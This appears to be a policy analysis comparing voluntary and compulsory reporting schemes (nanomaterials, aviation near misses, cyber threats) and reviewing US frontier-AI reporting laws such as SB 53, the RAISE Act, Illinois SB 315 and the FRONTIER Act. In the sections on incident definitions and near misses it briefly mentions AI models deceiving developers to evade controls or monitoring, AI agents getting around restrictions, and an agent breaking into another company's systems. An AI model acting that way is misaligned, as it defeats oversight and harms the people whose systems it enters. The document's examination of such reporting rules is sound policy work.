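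The government makes a similar comparison. Suppose the law would produce information worth 200 to it, so that a 30% chance of the law is worth 60. A deal then has to produce information worth at least 60 and cost the company no more than 30. If voluntary reporting yielded information at the same rate as the law, 2 for every 1 the company spent, only a deal costing the company exactly 30 would satisfy both sides. But voluntary agreements may do better. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) notes that they can reduce compliance costs by giving companies more flexibility, and can also reduce administrative costs. If the yield were 3 for every 1 spent, any deal costing the company between 20 and 30 would suit both sides, and the government would get information worth between 60 and 90, which is less than half of what the law would have produced.

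A company has less reason to agree to voluntary terms when the law becomes less likely. Suppose the law would cost the company 100. If the chance of it passing falls from 30% to 5%, because of an election for example, the most the company will accept in voluntary terms falls from 30 to 5. It then has reason to keep an earlier pledge that costs 30 only while it believes that breaking the pledge would revive the threat of the law, or would damage its reputation by more than the pledge costs.

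The threat can also come from powers the government already has, such as the export controls the Commerce Department used against Anthropic. A company that fears these powers does not need to predict how Congress might vote.

Companies have other reasons to sign. In *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements*, Delmas and Terlaak (2001) describe firms that use agreements to develop new skills ahead of competitors, show customers that they behave responsibly and reduce their regulatory burden. Governments can also offer rewards. According to Innes and Sam (2008), EPA gave companies in its voluntary Performance Track programme more flexible air permits, faster reviews of water permits and less frequent reporting requirements, though less frequent reporting would make little sense as a reward for providing information.

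A deal with a whole industry is harder to reach because each company would like the others to do the work. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that faced an emissions tax unless it met a collective target, and found that some firms would still have an incentive to take part. Suppose ten developers each expect a law to cost them 30, and lawmakers will drop it if the industry takes on voluntary reporting that costs 150 in total. Five developers can just afford this at 30 each, and if any of them left, the threat of the law would return. If a sixth joined, each would pay 25, but any one of them could then leave and the other five would still keep the deal going, so five developers end up reporting and five do not.

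Information from one developer is a poor substitute for information from another. If only five of ten developers report, the government can learn little from them about the other five's models, which may be the riskier ones. Partial participation may be tolerable with pollution, since a tonne less from one factory can make up for a tonne more from another.

Another objection is that the pledge may itself prevent the law. The company offers it for that purpose, so the government needs to judge accurately what it is giving up. In the example, officials who believed the law had a 30% chance of passing would be pleased with a pledge worth 90. If the true chance was 50%, they gave up an expected value of 100. Companies have an incentive to make officials underestimate the law's chances, and the officials who negotiate a pledge are often not the legislators who would have to pass the law. A pledge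 that commits the company to little can do the most damage if legislators take it as a reason to move on to other business.

*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) suggests that the causation may run the other way, with governments turning to weak voluntary agreements because political opposition has already made stronger measures impossible. The public then loses little from the pledge, since no law was coming. A weak pledge without a law is consistent with either explanation. Telling them apart would require knowing how much support the law had before the companies signed, and whether legislators who abandoned it gave the pledge as their reason.

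## How voluntary and mandatory reporting compared in earlier technologies

In theory, companies will volunteer some information but often hold back what officials most need. Governments have tried both voluntary and compulsory reporting in nanomaterials, aviation and cybersecurity, so these fields allow a rough check of the theory. Most makers of nanomaterials ignored requests for information. Pilots, by contrast, have been reporting their own mistakes to NASA since 1976. Companies' sharing of information about cyberattacks falls between these two cases.

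### Asking about nanomaterials

Nanomaterials are substances engineered at a scale of up to about 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). At that size a familiar substance can behave in new ways, which makes it useful and may also make it harmful. By the mid-2000s companies were putting nanomaterials into everyday products, but officials did not know which nanomaterials they were using or how much.

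In September 2006 Britain's environment department, Defra, opened a two-year voluntary scheme that asked companies and academics for data on the physical and toxic properties of the materials they worked with. The minister, Lord Rooker, called it "critical" that as many organisations as possible take part (Chemistry World, *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*). By April 2007 Defra had received six submissions and believed more were coming (Bergeson 2007, *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). A year later it had nine, none of them from the latest quarter. Defra paid for a telephone survey of companies and researchers, which recommended that the scheme's objectives and data requirements be "more clearly articulated" (Technology Law Source 2008).

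The final count was about 11, nine from industry and two from academia. That was fewer than the 37 replies Defra received when it consulted on the scheme beforehand (Defra, 2009).

In the United States, EPA opened a voluntary programme in January 2008. It asked companies to submit existing information within six months under the basic part, and to sponsor new tests under the in-depth part. EPA contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and promoted the programme at over 30 meetings. By the July deadline, 16 companies and associations had reported 91 materials, according to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009). By December, 29 had reported 123 materials, and four companies had joined the in-depth part.

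To see what was missing from the reports, EPA compared them with two databases of nanomaterials and consumer products. It estimated that companies had left out about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market and nearly two-thirds of the chemicals they were made from. (One chemical can come in many nanoscale forms.) These figures are rough because one database did not separate commercial products from research samples and the other relied on manufacturers' claims about their own products. The volunteers did cover the main types, including 12 of the 14 materials that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had chosen for safety testing.

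EPA judged the programme a success so far because in under a year it had learned a lot about what companies were making and what precautions they took. But very few submissions included toxicity studies, and EPA concluded that most companies were "not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials". *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data* (2009), from the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund, drew a harsher conclusion from the same figures. That criticism was right if the programme's purpose was to find out whether the materials were dangerous.

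TSCA already required companies to notify EPA of new chemicals, including some nanomaterials. But the agency treats substances with the same molecular identity as the same chemical whatever their particle size, so a nanoscale version of an existing chemical did not need a notice. Carbon nanotubes did, because EPA considered them distinct from graphite. Between January 2005 and the end of 2008, the agency reviewed more than fifty notices for new nanoscale chemicals. It required protective equipment for some, limited releases of others and ordered tests where it thought they were appropriate. The notices covered fewer materials than the volunteers' reports did, but EPA could act on them directly.

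The voluntary programme also exposed gaps in compliance with that duty. EPA identified 18 materials in the submissions that might count as new chemicals and followed up with several companies that needed to file notices or enquiries about their nanotubes and fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules). These findings were useful to EPA but gave other companies a reason not to volunteer. Technology Law Source (2009) suggested that several participants should be relieved by the report's disclaimer that its findings were not official policy.

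### Making nanomaterial reports compulsory

Since 2013, France has required companies that make, import or distribute at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial a year to file an annual report on its identity, quantity and use. In the first round, 933 companies and other organisations filed 3,409 declarations, according to the Food Packaging Forum. More than thirty times as many organisations reported in France as took part in the American programme, although France has about a fifth of the population of the United States.

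Those numbers exaggerate the difference, because several companies can each file a declaration as one substance moves from factory to shop. Bergeson and Hutton's *French Ministry Publishes Report on Nanomaterial Registrations Received in 2015* reports that declarations rose to 10,417 in 2014 and 14,584 in 2015. *French nanomaterials register triples in second year* (CosmeticsDesign-Europe, 2014) attributes the 2014 increase to more notifications from distributors and formulators (companies that mix nanomaterials into products). The number of substances is a fairer comparison. The first French reports covered an estimated 243 to 422, while the American volunteers had reported 123 materials based on 58 chemicals. France therefore learned of about two to seven times as many, depending on how finely one divides them. It also collected its reports five years later, when there may have been more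 to report.

The French reports also had problems. Officials excluded nearly a fifth of the first year's declarations from their analysis because companies had declared the materials by mistake. The wide range in the estimated number of substances suggests that many of the remaining declarations were vague. ANSES, the health agency that manages the register, assessed it after eight years and found that "insufficient quantity or quality of data" made nanomaterials hard to trace and the information hard for health agencies to use. By then the agency had about 52,000 declarations to analyse, according to CosmeticOBS.

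The law had made companies report their materials, but the descriptions were still poor. Companies had to report each material's identity, quantity and use, but they did not have to find out whether it was toxic. American chemical notices had the same weakness.

In January 2017, nine years after asking for volunteers, EPA adopted a mandatory rule too. Companies had to report once on nanoscale materials they had made or processed in the previous three years, and to give notice before starting on new ones. They had to include health and safety information they already had or could reasonably obtain, but they did not have to run tests. The voluntary programme's main advantage over a rule was speed, as it had given EPA information on 91 materials within six months.

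### How a pilot reports a mistake

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning on to TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, began a programme in 1975 to collect reports of such near misses. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA had NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, receive and analyse the reports instead. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives tens of thousands of reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

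Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and descends 500 feet below the assigned altitude, but nobody is hurt. The pilot sends NASA an account of what happened, with a detachable strip giving the pilot's name and contact details. NASA's analysts read the account and may telephone the pilot with questions. They stamp the strip with the date and send it back, keeping no record of the name. The account, without identifying details, goes into a public database. If it points to a hazard others could meet, such as a misleading chart, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it, but it cannot order anyone to act.

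The FAA may learn of the same mistake separately, for example from radar, and open a case. It can still find that the pilot broke a rule and record the violation. But if the pilot produces the stamped strip showing that they filed the report within ten days, the FAA will not impose a fine or suspend the licence. It also cannot use the report itself as evidence.

This immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or conduct showing that the person is unqualified or incompetent to fly. It is also unavailable to anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

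Accident reports, by contrast, are required by law. The aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent investigator, if someone dies or is seriously injured or if the aircraft is substantially damaged. The same duty covers some serious incidents even if nobody is hurt, such as a fire in flight or a flight control failure. After an accident, the operator must also file a written report within ten days. The voluntary system therefore deals mainly with events that an authority would struggle to discover, such as a moment of confusion in the cockpit that had no consequences.

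The NASA system clearly persuaded large numbers of people to report their own errors to a government agency, year after year. Convergence Analysis (2024), a research group that reviewed AI regulation, described the system as noted for "drastically reducing the fatality rate in US aviation", but the evidence for so large an effect is weak. At about the time the system began, the FAA also started to require airliners to carry devices that warn the crew when they are flying too close to the ground, which directly addressed the cause of the TWA crash.

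### Sharing information about cyberattacks

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encouraged companies to tell the US government about cyber threats by protecting them from lawsuits over what they shared. Companies mostly share "indicators", technical clues such as the internet address of a server that attackers are using. In 2016 the government set up a free service, now run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), through which participants send indicators and automatically receive those sent by others.

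Audits by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, found that the service had 104 participants in 2016, including federal agencies, and 304 in 2020. It had 88 in 2023 and 105 in 2024, according to DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The number of non-federal participants fell from 252 in 2020 to 87 in 2024. Some of these are information-sharing centres that pass warnings on to their own members, so the service reaches more organisations than it has participants.

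The number of indicators participants shared varied even more, from 12 million in 2020 to about 800,000 in 2022 and 10 million in 2024. According to The Record, most of the drop came when one federal agency stopped contributing because of what the inspector general called "unspecified security concerns" about moving the data. Most of the recovery came from one private cybersecurity platform, which joined in March 2024 and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants.

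Inspectors general from seven parts of the government later reached a more favourable conclusion, that sharing had improved in 2023 and 2024 (IC OIG, *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act*, 2025). This is hard to interpret because, although volume did increase, most of the improvement will be lost if the platform leaves. Volume is also a poor guide to usefulness. An earlier audit, DHS OIG (2022), found that CISA had made "limited progress" on the quality of the information even while participation was growing.

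The participants the auditors interviewed for the 2025 report found the service useful. But only ten of the 135 they approached replied, and satisfied users were probably more likely to respond.

The 2015 Act did not require companies to report attacks on them. Congress added that duty in 2022, after the SolarWinds attack had spread through government and company networks and ransomware had shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline. The *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act* gives organisations in sectors such as energy, water and health care 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The duty takes effect only once CISA issues a detailed rule. The proposed rule would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* (2026).

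CISA published that proposal in 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the final version. Many commenters had asked it to cover fewer organisations and require less of them. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and it was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). More than four and a half years after the law passed, reporting incidents to CISA is still voluntary for everyone except civilian federal agencies, so nobody can yet compare how much CISA learns from voluntary and mandatory reporting.

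The voluntary law's future is also uncertain. It lapsed on 1 October 2025, and Congress has since renewed it through short extensions. The latest expires on 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Three dozen business groups have urged Congress to renew it, according to Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*. Businesses evidently value the legal protection, even though few use the government's automated service.

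### Why pilots reported and companies did not

One difference is that individuals report to NASA, while Defra and EPA relied on companies to report. A pilot who misreads a chart can tell NASA without the airline's permission. Two pilots and a controller may all notice the same mistake, so NASA may still learn of it if one of them stays silent. If each independently has a 30% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one does is about 66%. With nanomaterials, a single decision by a company's managers or lawyers could keep a product off EPA's list.

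But companies do sometimes report voluntarily, as Eli Lilly and Genentech did to win the NIH's approval. The platform that supplied most of the cyber indicators in 2024 was also a company, though it was sharing information about attackers, which is much less awkward than admitting its own faults. The FAA's experience suggests that individuals' willingness to report depends on who receives the reports, since pilots were wary of the agency's first programme.

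Pilots who file a report also gain protection from a fine or a suspension, whereas makers of nanomaterials gained very little from reporting. Defra wanted the information partly to inform debate about "the nature of appropriate controls", so a company that submitted data might be helping to bring about its own regulation. EPA's scheme raised a similar worry. The law firm WilmerHale (2008) told clients that the data would give EPA a better basis for future action on particular materials. It also argued that industry as a whole had an interest in the programme's success. However, each company could share in that benefit without submitting any data, and the same problem weakens industry-wide pledges.

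Immunity from a penalty rewards pilots for reporting a mistake only because the FAA can impose the penalty and often has its own means of detecting the mistake. EPA had no penalty to waive for companies that didn't report existing chemicals in nanoscale form, because the law didn't require them to. It could have offered leniency to companies that volunteered information and turned out to have missed a compulsory notice, which might have persuaded more companies to volunteer.

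The cyber case shows that legal protection is not enough by itself. The number of participants from outside the federal government using CISA's service fell from 252 in 2020 to 71 in 2023, although companies had the same protection from lawsuits in both years. The auditors blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep participants. Recruitment probably matters, but EPA's long campaign produced only 29 participants, so recruitment cannot make up for a weak reason to join. Companies that join CISA's service can also receive others' indicators without contributing any.

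A neutral recipient seems to have helped aviation reporting. The switch from the FAA to NASA is the closest any of these cases comes to an experiment, because the reporters and the subject stayed the same. EPA and Defra, by contrast, asked for information that they might later use to regulate the people who sent it. Yet CISA lost most of its participants even though it has little power over private companies. Companies have less reason to stay silent when the recipient cannot punish them, but they may still not bother to report.

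The remaining difference is that aviation law requires accidents to be reported, so authorities do not rely on goodwill to learn about the events that matter most. This duty also makes immunity easier to defend politically, because an airline cannot use a confidential report to hide a crash. Most companies have had no such duty to report cybersecurity incidents, so CISA can collect millions of indicators without learning which organisations attackers have broken into.

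A duty covering the worst cases does not always encourage voluntary reports about the rest, though. EPA had a duty for new chemicals alongside its voluntary programme, and volunteers risked revealing that they had broken it. Aviation rules tell pilots in advance which reports carry immunity, but EPA's volunteers had no such assurance.

### What counts as success

The comparison is unfair to the nanomaterials schemes in one important respect. EPA could estimate that 90% of materials were missing because it had databases to compare the reports with. Nobody has a list of all the near misses in American aviation, so the share that pilots report is unknown and could also be 10%.

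A warning system can work at that rate. Suppose a confusing chart misleads 50 crews a year and each crew has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that NASA gets at least one report that year is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%. But if only one company makes a particular nanomaterial, and it has a 10% chance of reporting, the regulator has a 90% chance of never hearing about the material. Voluntary reporting suits hazards that recur in many places, even when most people don't report them, but it is a bad way to compile a complete list.

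The cases differ in other ways that could explain the results. Pilots share the danger aboard the aircraft, whereas a chemical company's managers rarely inhale the substances it makes. A pilot can describe a near miss from memory, but a company has to pay for a toxicity study. Aviation was also an established industry with strong professional norms when its reporting system began, while many nanomaterials were still in the laboratory. Only one of the three cases was a clear success, so no one can tell how much each difference contributed.

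For reports about model capabilities, frontier AI looks more like nanomaterials, because one developer's report cannot substitute for another's. Voluntary reporting would be weakest for these reports. The French register suggests that a legal duty would lead more companies to report, and that officials would need to specify closely what reports must contain and check their contents.

Near misses with AI fit the NASA model better, at least where the same fault recurs. Several customers may see an AI agent get around the same kind of restriction, and many employees at a developer may know about a failed safeguard. In 2024 Convergence Analysis pointed out that AI had no voluntary, confidential system of this kind, and proposed that an organisation without regulatory powers collect the reports.

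NASA's aviation reporting system would not transfer easily to AI developers' staff, however. The FAA licenses pilots, so it can encourage them to report by promising not to suspend their licences. AI engineers have no such licence, and those who stay silent probably do so because they fear their employer or have signed a confidentiality agreement. To get their reports, an agency would have to protect the engineers from their employer, which it cannot do just by promising not to penalise them.

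## Reporting duties in United States law

President Biden created the first US requirement that AI developers report to the government, and President Trump abolished it less than fifteen months later. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have enacted similar requirements, and members of Congress have proposed replacing them with a federal one.

### Executive Order 14110

The order, signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports from any company training or planning to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations). No publicly known model had used that much computing power. For models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

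Companies had to report their training plans, their safety test results, and how they protected the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power, so officials could learn of a large training run even if the developer didn't report it.

Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law best known for letting presidents prioritise military orders. Section 705 of the Act also lets the president require reports "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Wilful refusal can bring a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had used these powers to require developers to report.

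In September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent rule. Every quarter, a company would have to say whether it had passed the threshold or expected to within six months. Commerce would then send it questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The department expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. Commerce had not issued a final version when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

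Critics doubted that the Act allowed any of this. Commerce had mostly used section 705 to survey particular industries, such as semiconductor makers. The critics thought a standing duty to report on commercial products that the government had not ordered looked like regulation, which Congress should decide on. Defenders replied that the text covers reports required by regulation, and that the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. The defenders had the better argument on training plans and the security of weights, which bear directly on what industry can supply to the armed forces. Their argument was weaker on results from testing whether a chatbot could help a terrorist, which are less like an industrial survey. Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the question.

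A duty that rests on an executive order can take effect quickly but lasts only as long as presidents want it to. A final rule would have been somewhat harder to undo, because the new administration would normally have had to take public comments before repealing it, though it could have stopped enforcing the rule in the meantime. Section 705 was also due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed it.

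Federal arrangements have since been voluntary, including the accord that six companies signed in September 2026. The executive order of June 2026 leaves it to the director of the National Security Agency to set a computing threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. But all three state laws still use Biden's figure of 10²⁶.

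### Three state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but the California Legislature found in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, that June. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The replacement, which she signed in March 2026, closely follows California's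 law and no longer bars any release on safety grounds. Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only if revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
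| What they file | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | The same as New York, plus a redacted audit report |
| With whom | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; incident and audit reports also go to the Attorney General |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk |
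| Deadline for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Same, but the office must agree to another schedule | Same as New York |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | Same as New York |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

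Developers also have to publish two documents that they do not file with the state, so state officials read the same redacted versions as everyone else. Large developers must publish a safety framework. All frontier developers must publish a model report when they release a new or substantially modified model, though only large developers have to summarise their catastrophic risk assessments in it.

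The three states' laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world, according to Crowell & Moring. The firm reports that only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, but that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Under the revenue test, a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold little is exempt from most of the duties. It must still report incidents, but in all three states only large developers can be fined for failing to do so. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, states this for California in its summary.

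### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three laws share a definition of a critical safety incident that covers four kinds of event.

A developer must report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's best model, the developer would not have to report this on this ground unless someone was killed or injured. The injury might come many months later, and the developer might never learn that its model was involved.

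It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
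- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Property damage alone is enough, but a fall in share prices does not count, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. On the most natural reading, the harm must actually reach these totals, so a pathogen that a model helped to design could kill 40 people without triggering a report. A cyberattack also qualifies only if humans were not overseeing the model. If criminals closely supervised a model while it shut down a power grid, the attack would not qualify, however much damage it did.

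Loss of control of a frontier model is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury. The laws do not define loss of control.

Deception is the only ground for reporting that requires no harm. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge that risk, so if it decides an episode was minor, officials will have no report to dispute.

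When an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, as happened at Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models) in 2026, the break-in alone does not meet the definition. The definition works better for disasters, which officials would probably hear about anyway, than for the early warnings that only a developer can give.

### When the clock starts

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. Illinois gives them 72 hours from when they know enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, and New York uses the same test alongside the date on which the company reaches a firm conclusion. If a company sees strong signs of an incident on 1 March and its investigators confirm it on 20 March, the Illinois report is due on 4 March. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 March and had until 4 April.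 Illinois's rule is better for people whom a later incident could harm, because a company cannot gain time by investigating slowly.

The report can be very short. It has to give the date, explain why the event qualifies and describe it in a "short and plain statement". California's form also asks whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Developers may send corrections later but do not have to, and none of the laws requires them to explain the cause. New York's office can add requirements by rule, including requirements to provide information after an incident. *Trust but Verify* lists, among California's remaining tasks, ensuring that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

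### Risks from models used in-house

Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This is the only regular report that gives officials information about a model before its release. In California the summaries are due every three months, but a developer can switch to another reasonable schedule just by notifying the state in writing.

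Three months is long enough for a developer to start using a model internally and announce it publicly before the next summary is due. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it, so if a summary had been filed just before internal use began, the next one would have reached the state well after the announcement. The duty also covers only assessments the developer has done. A developer's framework must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use, so doing no assessments would be awkward, but the developer decides how often to do them and how thorough they are.

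### Making a company keep its own promises

A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside testers and how it protects model weights. The state does not approve the framework, but a company that breaks a published commitment can face a penalty of up to $1 million. The company also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, though the laws excuse statements made reasonably and in good faith.

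The laws give company lawyers a reason to replace precise commitments with vague ones. If a framework promises that outside experts will test every new model for two weeks before release, the attorney general can sue a company that skips the tests. There is almost nothing to enforce if the framework says only that the company "may consult outside experts where appropriate". A company can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

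To limit vagueness, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, whereas California asks how they "approach" it. Neither state sets a minimum standard for the safeguards themselves.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just over the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. A company would probably worry more about the damage to its reputation from a state lawsuit over safety.

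### Who sees the reports

Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records requests in all three states. California and Illinois may share incident reports with the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. California's sharing provision does not mention internal-use summaries, which the emergency office must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. A summary describing a model with unusual hacking skills could therefore stay in an office that does not specialise in cybersecurity. New York's law explicitly allows its office to share the summaries with other government bodies.

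California, New York and Illinois will each publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's is due from 2027. New York's is due from 2028 and Illinois's from 2029. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep readers from guessing which company an incident involved.

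### Employees and auditors

California and Illinois also protect certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager, and developers may not punish them for it or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give the employee monthly updates on the investigation.

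SB 53 protects employees who report dangers only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. California defines these incidents more broadly for this purpose. According to FindLaw, the definition covers any foundation model, not just frontier models, and includes the theft of weights that leads to property damage. Other employees have less protection if they report something dangerous but legal, though according to METR, California's general employment law protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, but the state's labour law protects employees who report serious dangers to public safety.

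Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that California has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, by contrast, requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check its compliance with the rules on frameworks and model reports. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company, and its fee may not depend on its findings. It can read unredacted documents, but the company may require it to read them on site and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

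The audit checks whether a company followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe. An auditor could confirm that the two weeks of outside testing took place without judging whether two weeks was enough. The audit is still useful because officials would otherwise have to rely on the company's own account. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the state receives the redacted version of the audit report.

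### Objections to compulsory reporting

Developers worry that reports will expose their trade secrets. The laws address this through the records exemptions and by allowing redactions, which the developer must explain as far as it safely can. California also requires the developer to keep the unredacted version for five years. The Constitution gives companies some protection too. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses data it had promised by statute to keep confidential. Hackers could still steal the reports from a state agency. Agencies can reduce that risk by collecting only the technical detail they will use.

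Reporting requirements may also conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts generally allow the government to require companies to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their products. But in 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of two state reporting laws. One required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, and the other required online businesses to assess the risk that children would see harmful material. The court thought both laws forced companies to express views on controversial subjects.

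Incident reports look fairly safe from this challenge because they cover what happened and when. Risk assessments are more vulnerable because they require judgement. California can argue that its law only requires developers to describe how they test their own products, much as a chemical company does, and that developers can choose their own methods. That argument seems strong for weapons and cyberattacks, which are much further from political debate than hate speech is.

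Companies with more than $500 million in revenue should be able to meet the basic duties at modest cost. They can put most of what they must publish in the system cards they already produce, which the laws accept as compliance. Illinois's audits will cost more. If the number of models above the threshold grows as analysts expect, the laws could also apply to companies well behind the frontier. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but any change would require legislation.

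Companies also complain that the rules differ from state to state. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois law as part of an "emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the best reply, that all three states use the same core template. The remaining differences rarely conflict. Filing three times is a nuisance, but a company that reports every incident to all three states within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred will meet every ordinary deadline. A fourth state with its own definition of an incident would strengthen the complaint.

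### Federal pre-emption and the FRONTIER Act

Congress can pre-empt, or override, state laws with federal law. The president cannot do so by order alone, but Trump signed an order aimed at state AI laws a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The order set up a Justice Department team to challenge such laws in court and directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would displace conflicting state rules.

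In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a broad discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). On 23 July they introduced a narrower bill based on part of it, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with two more sponsors from each party. The House referred the bill to two committees the same day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of early September.

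The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require more than any of the state laws. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. Theft of model weights and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. Any frontier developer that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, including smaller developers, which currently face no fines. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and receive unredacted copies of what companies publish.

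The bill would also replace the states' revenue test by defining a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years. This definition would cover well-funded start-ups with few sales. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire a government-licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, which the Illinois auditors do not have to do. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, said the bill covers "only the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

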